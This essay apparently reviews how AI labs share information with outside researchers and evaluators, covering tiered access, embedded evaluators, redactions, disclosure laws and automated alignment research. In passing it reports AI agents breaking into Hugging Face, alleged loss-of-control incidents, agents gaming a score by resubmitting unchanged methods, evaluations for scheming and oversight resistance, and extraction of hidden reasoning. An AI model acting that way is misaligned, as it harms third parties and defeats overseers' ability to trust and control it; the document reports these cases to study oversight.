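An outside researcher who has only the finished model can show that it hides mistakes, but she can only guess why. To find the cause, she needs the copies of the model saved during training and the records of what the lab rewarded. If she doesn't have them, her readers may adopt her guess as a working assumption, even though staff at the lab could check it in an afternoon.

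In practice, access doesn't always follow this order. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and read its activations without asking anyone, but usually gets no training records. An evaluator inside a lab may see the rewards without learning how the model is designed.

### Who gets which level

Anyone can pay for the first two levels on most released models, and Anthropic's fellows mostly work with those too, although they have mentors inside the company. Customers often don't see all of a model's written reasoning. Xataka (2026) reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and blamed it partly on people linked to Moonshot AI. Competitors can use this reasoning to copy a model, but researchers need the same text to check whether the reasoning is honest, so a lab that hides it from competitors also hides it from researchers.

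Specialist organisations see more. OpenAI has let outside testers try early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers of GPT-5 looked at scheming, resistance to oversight and hacking, among other things. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. These arrangements are designed to assess danger, so they offer little to a university group that wants to know why a training method stops working on larger models.

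Labs used to release a new model to everyone at once, but in 2026 they gave the most capable ones first to organisations they trusted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. In the autumn, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cybersecurity workers, and paying customers were to get it after more safety tests. Xataka points out that Google itself published Argon's results and that few outsiders could check them.

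Outsiders may also be studying a different product from the one insiders know. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and the development of AI models. If Fable refuses a task or does it badly, a researcher can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard interfered. AI researchers are especially likely to have this problem because the safeguards cover their own field.

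Access can also stop without warning. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. Someone halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 would have had to wait or start again on another model, and nobody could have repeated a finished experiment until access returned. This is a good reason to do long projects on open-weight models, even less capable ones, because a university keeps any copy it has downloaded.

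### What outsiders did when insiders got a better tool

The best evidence on unequal access comes from computer security. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large US companies to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Independent bug hunters, who search companies' code for flaws and earn a bounty for each valid report, had only public models. On a test of building working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison, scored 40.7.

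Mosk compared 13 firms that had access to the model with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had barred from it throughout. He used official records of disclosed flaws from January 2024 to October 2026. As a check, he compared the 13 with 26 large firms outside China. That comparison stops at May 2026 because in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations without naming them. A third comparison added a few Russian firms.

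Relative to the Chinese firms, those with Mythos more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month. They took no longer to fix the flaws people reported. The two groups had followed similar trends before the model arrived, and a test using a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect. But Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, and China has its own disclosure rules, so the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have kept following similar trends without Glasswing. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its rules around the launch and found none. His figures count the flaws that firms disclosed, which may differ from the number they found.

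After insiders at these firms got a much better tool, outside researchers reported about half as many flaws in the firms' code. Those who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were just as likely as before to be active in a given month, so they had moved to code where the tool wasn't in use rather than given up.

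This is encouraging for people who think labs and outsiders can divide the work well, but bug hunters had advantages that most researchers lack. Anthropic published the names of its main partners, so bug hunters knew where the competition had become harder. Companies also tell bug hunters quickly if someone has already reported the same bug, while a doctoral student may not learn that someone else did the same research first until she has finished her thesis, if at all.

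Software flaws are also numerous and mostly separate. A person who can find them in one company's browser can probably find them in another's, and each flaw is worth fixing regardless of the rest. Bottlenecks in AI research aren't like that, and the skills needed to study one may take years to learn. The bug hunters moved to code where they could still find flaws, and Mosk's counts don't show that this was the code that most needed attention. An academic doing the same might move to a topic that is easy to publish on.

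The study suggests that outsiders make better use of their time when they are told plainly where insiders are strong. They didn't need the model, or anything Anthropic knew about building it, to do so.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab, with access to its models and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

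On 13 October Reuters reported that the private negotiations had gone differently. Two unnamed people said that both companies had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That bar would make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two labs have the same problem.

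Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators, but that those it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but wasn't asking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts. Both replies are compatible with the sources' account, since one source said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

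Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced its terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees got office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, on the lower two of three tiers. Those on the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that was reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started on this tier. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

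Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Without the design, METR could not calculate Claude's opaque serial depth, even if it worked from Anthropic's offices. Opaque serial depth is Google DeepMind's measure of how much a model could work out without showing its reasoning.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

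The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, has six people working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them in line. UA.News reports that they can see relevant code, data and rewards, and can question versions of a model saved during training. This access covers the bottom rows of the table, though only for agreed models, periods and claims. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain these limits in public as an essential part of the deal.

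One of Apollo's conditions limits how it can report tacit knowledge. Its staff may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and they can't publish what they learn in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps office gossip out of Apollo's reports, but much of what outsiders lack is knowledge that engineers share in casual conversation. An engineer might tell Apollo that nobody on the team trusts a certain test any more, and Apollo might have no document to support it.

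In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. His first criticism seems right, since an ordinary employee doesn't work from a list of agreed claims. However, OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

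Both companies choose who assesses them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator that upsets a lab could lose that access.

Some evidence suggests that relying on developers for access affects what evaluators write. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records. They planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits, and got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from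 inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This shows that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome verdict and keep its access, though one case can't show that labs never punish critics.

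### When a trade secret is evidence of risk

If a lab discovered a way to train models with a third of the usual computing power, rivals would pay a great deal to know how it works. The method would also be evidence of danger, because the lab's models might improve much faster than outsiders expect, and limiting the supply of chips would do less to slow them down. Redacting the method would protect the lab's investment, but it would also withhold the evidence outsiders need to believe a warning about that danger.

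For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development, which could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought the use of AI probably explained much of the change.

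METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but a lab that cared only about keeping its lead would also make it.

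Information that is less secret can matter too. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up in its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just under two, but readers of the public version could not tell it was so close. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

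In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Researchers can still use some of the information METR obtained. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Dates like these help measure the information gap.

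METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that a shortage of data or computing power, or limits on improving algorithms, would halt Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident in this result because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Since even evaluators with internal data and access to staff had to revise their view, someone working only from published papers has probably got some of it wrong.

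However, a student working on ways to use less data can't tell from METR's answer whether her work is out of date. She learns that data probably isn't about to run out at Anthropic, but not what the company did about it. Evaluators aim to judge whether a lab's models are dangerous, not to help other researchers decide what to work on.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Communication between a lab's staff and its evaluators depends partly on formal rules and partly on whether employees feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, over confidential information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, confirms the dismissals and gives both sides' accounts.

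Two of the three researchers linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she still had from earlier work and had tried to get removed.

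OpenAI said that all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that the employees' public letter left out. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The company signed its four agreements the following month.

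OpenAI hasn't said what breach it fired the three safety researchers for. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation. That account fits both deliberate leaking and an honest disagreement about how much an evaluator needed to know, and nobody outside OpenAI can settle which it was.

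Whichever account is true, OpenAI's list of authorised employees may reassure colleagues who have become more careful, because those on it know they are allowed to talk to evaluators. But the list may also keep an evaluator from ever meeting the engineer who knows what went wrong.

### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A lab can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law doesn't protect an employee who tells them more than her employer wanted.

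The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

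Besides the quarterly reports on models used internally, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents, which are due within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports without identifying the companies. Researchers might learn from it that several labs lost control of an agent, but they will learn this late and probably without the technical cause.

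The European Union's AI Act works in a similar way. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content, but they give the fuller technical documentation to regulators, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers also report serious incidents with the most capable models to the EU's AI Office. Under these laws, officials learn a good deal from companies, but little of it reaches researchers. An official who learns that a certain kind of monitor keeps failing has no duty to tell the university groups that are building one.

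Lawsuits may reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That count is the state's allegation, and OpenAI may dispute which incidents belong in it. If the case goes to trial, engineers' records of some of those incidents could become public without OpenAI's consent, although a judge can seal any trade secrets.

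## Whether outside research reaches the problems that matter

Outside researchers who learn little from the labs might still work on the right problems, through good judgement or luck. If they do, the research should show outsiders covering topics that the labs neglect, labs using methods that outsiders invented, and few cases of outsiders unknowingly repeating work that a lab had already finished or abandoned.

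Coverage is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can count published papers by topic. Outsiders can tell that a lab used an outside method only if the lab mentions it, and proving that an outsider's project was redundant usually requires records that only the lab has.

### What each side covers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to help select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics, such as alignment, privacy and security, and ethics and bias (though a note to one chart names GPT-4o-mini instead). They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out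 of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias. This roughly fits a productive division of labour, with universities still studying a subject that companies have dropped.

They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of AI. After credit was divided, universities had 3,578 papers in total and companies had 1,527, so the table also gives rates.

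| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

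Universities did relatively more research on medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies did more on accuracy, which includes coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), perhaps because customers complain about them. Neither group wrote much about copyright or about how models influence people. None of the papers on influence covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

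Outside researchers may avoid some subjects because they lack the data. A university can test whether a public model gives bad medical advice, but to study whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it, researchers would need months of users' conversations, which the companies keep private.

The word lists were narrow. The medical list covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search would miss a paper about patients that used none of those words. The lists probably miss papers from both groups, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the totals. The sample also leaves out every university outside the United States and non-profits such as Redwood Research, so it understates what outsiders cover.

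A bigger problem is that published papers can't show what a lab studies privately. A company could test its models' persuasiveness every week and publish nothing. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, and some of those discuss persuasion. The counts show which subjects company papers cover, but a lab may know a subject well without publishing papers on it.

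In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later research papers and other sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to interpret the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison favours outsiders, because the researchers found the outside sources by searching for each subject, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out.

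Outsiders did best on subjects where they could test the model themselves, such as bias and harmful content. They had almost no information about the people who label data and moderate content, since only the developer knows who they are and what they earn. About 8% of developers' reports covered these workers.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Reports on energy use and emissions were more common until 2023, so companies know how to write them. Academic work can make up for what a company doesn't report when researchers can answer the question with a public model, but much less when the answer is in the company's records.

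### Attacks and defences

Research on the security of AI systems is also unbalanced, with more papers on attacks than on defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In 15 other surveys that allowed a comparison, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one on average.

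This could be a sensible arrangement, in which outsiders find weaknesses and companies repair them. Zhang suggests, as one of several possible causes, that companies don't publish their defences, and points to a review that reported no known industry defences against several ways of copying a model. If companies have such defences, the literature makes AI systems look less protected than they are, and a student may spend a year inventing something that a lab already uses.

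But Zhang's figures suggest that company secrecy isn't the main cause. The cited papers from security conferences included 2.1 on attacks for each one on defence. The ratio was 1.1 for AI conferences and journals, and papers from some of the largest, including NeurIPS and ICML, leaned towards defence. Secrecy should reduce the number of defence papers everywhere, so the difference probably has more to do with what reviewers reward. A defence paper has to show that a method withstands many attacks, including ones designed to get round it, without making the model much worse, while an attack paper only has to break one system under favourable conditions.

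The totals also depend on which reviews Zhang included. One review, of attacks that work without access to a model's internals, cited 34 attack papers for each defence paper.

Outsiders who specialise in attacks still need to know which weaknesses are worth finding. The bug hunters who changed targets under Project Glasswing knew which companies had the better tool, but a university group that breaks a public model usually can't tell whether the lab already has a fix ready for the next version.

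### Outside methods that labs took up

Company researchers read academic work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) traced the references in 17,783 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. Throughout that period, more than half of the citations in company papers were to academic work, although the share has fallen since 2017, when the Transformer was introduced. Papers that mentioned GPUs or similar hardware cited academic work less than other papers did.

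A citation shows that someone knew of a paper, but they may not have used its method. Particular methods give better evidence.

FlashAttention came mainly from Stanford in May 2022. A Transformer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs up to 100 million comparisons. Standard software wrote the full table of results to the GPU's large, slow memory and then read it back. Tri Dao and his colleagues processed the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, keeping running totals so that they never had to store the whole table. Their method gave the same answer and spent much less time moving data.

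In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta credited Stanford's FlashAttention for part of its code. PyTorch, the software many researchers use to train models, added FlashAttention a month later, less than a year after the Stanford paper came out.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), also from Stanford, followed in May 2023. Labs had been teaching models from human preferences in two steps. They trained a second model to predict which answers people would like, then used reinforcement learning to make the main model produce such answers. DPO skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces

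loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*w*) / π₀(*w*) ) − log( π(*l*) / π₀(*l*) ) ] )

Here π(*w*) and π(*l*) are the probabilities that the model in training gives the preferred and rejected answers. The π₀ terms are the same probabilities in a frozen copy from before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1.

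Meta reported in July 2024 that it had used DPO for Llama 3. It had also tried reinforcement learning, but found that DPO needed less computing at large scale. That December, OpenAI began offering DPO to customers who fine-tune its models. This shows that OpenAI thought the method useful, but not that it trains its own models with DPO.

In late 2024, Keller Jordan and his collaborators set records in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which OpenAI's long-running model later took part. They used Muon, a rule they had developed for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Jordan later joined OpenAI. In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that it had trained with a version of Muon. In an earlier trial on a model with about 53 billion parameters, some internal scores had grown so large that training could become unstable, so Moonshot limited them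 from the start when it trained K2. People training speedrun models, which are hundreds of times smaller than the trial model, would have struggled to discover that problem.

In all three cases, outsiders could see the bottleneck for themselves. Stanford's researchers could measure where a GPU wasted time because they used the same kind of chip as many companies. OpenAI had described its two-step training in 2022, so others knew how awkward it was. Contestants in the speedrun timed every run. We can learn much less from these successes about problems that appear only inside a lab, such as a monitor that fails on long internal tasks.

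The known examples of academic methods used in the labs are the ones that succeeded. Nobody outside the labs knows how many others they tried and dropped, or adopted without saying so. A better estimate of how often labs use outside research would come from taking a random sample of outside papers from one year and asking lab staff which methods they had tested and which they still used.

### Repeated work

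Some outsiders deliberately repeat a lab's work. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, several groups tried to reproduce it. One group, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began publishing its progress that October in a series called *O1 Replication Journey*. These groups knew that OpenAI had already developed the method, and they wanted to make it public.

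Cases of outsiders unknowingly repeating a lab's work are much harder to document. The Shanghai group explored trees of possible reasoning steps and used another model to score them. Three months later DeepSeek reported that it had given up on similar ideas. DeepSeek didn't date its attempts, so nobody outside can say whether it had stopped before the Shanghai group began. The group also used the trees for a different purpose, to produce training examples.

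Clear public cases of outside AI researchers unknowingly repeating a lab's private work are rare, but secrecy would hide them even if they were common. The researcher and the reviewers think the result is new, and lab staff who recognise it would have to reveal their own unpublished work to say so. The researcher may find out only if she later joins the lab.

An older case from cryptography shows how long this can take. In 1974, IBM researchers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed their own cipher, which became the US Data Encryption Standard, to resist it. They kept the attack secret. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it in 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed only in 1994 that the company had known about it for 20 years.

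Biham and Shamir had repeated IBM's work without knowing it, but the repetition was useful because it let every cipher designer guard against the attack. An audit of the AI labs would therefore have to count overlaps and also judge whether publication told anyone else something useful. To find the overlaps, an auditor could take a hundred outside papers and search a lab's older experiment records for the same results. The closest case to pure waste would be an outside researcher repeating a lab's unpublished failed experiment and not publishing the failure either.

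### Automated researchers and 28 people's ideas

Outsiders may soon find that software has repeated their work too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether Claude could find a training method that reduces a known fault in a model, which is a common kind of safety research. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was in its fellowship programme, and Wen is at UC Berkeley.

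The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but were not allowed to train the small model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

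The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, which multiplies them together before taking a root. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0. A method therefore had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. It also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

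For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers through the company Surge AI. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues then ran the experiments. The researchers had no chance to see a score and try again.

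The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic cautions that the comparison is not really direct, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues add that the automated result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. They also note that researchers at frontier labs might have more time and stronger reasons to do well.

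Anthropic's chart for deception should also be read with care. It shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. A fairer comparison would give people two days, the same chips as the agents, and a score after every attempt.

An agent still cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding chips, which is less than the $1,200 for a single human proposal that took the full eight hours.

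Outsiders can use this system too, because Anthropic released the code and the main experiments used small models that anyone can download. A university group with a modest budget could run the same kind of search without inside knowledge. But a doctoral student who plans to spend three years on one more training method for a well-measured fault should probably reconsider, because someone else may get a better result in two days.

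The agents also depended heavily on published research. On power seeking, 95% of their methods trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, mostly with DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When they stopped the agents from reading each other's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that isolation wastes effort.

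People and agents who read the same papers may have the same ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best automated method both trained the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. To add something, an outsider therefore has to look further from the published literature or work on problems that have no score yet.

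Building good tests is one of these problems. When AI agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On a second benchmark it closed only 2% of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 11.9%. Agents can improve a score quickly, but someone has to make sure that the score measures the fault. Outsiders have built many of the current benchmarks, but to build the next ones they need to know which faults the labs are seeing in new models.

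Much alignment research has no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even where the rules were clear, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A subtly wrong argument that a model is safe would be much harder to catch than this kind of cheating, which is easy to define. Outside experts could help find the errors if labs let them read the argument.

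Only Anthropic could run one part of the experiment. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only those faults, and Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that score, so the model it trained may differ more from the released one in real use. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't released the early version.
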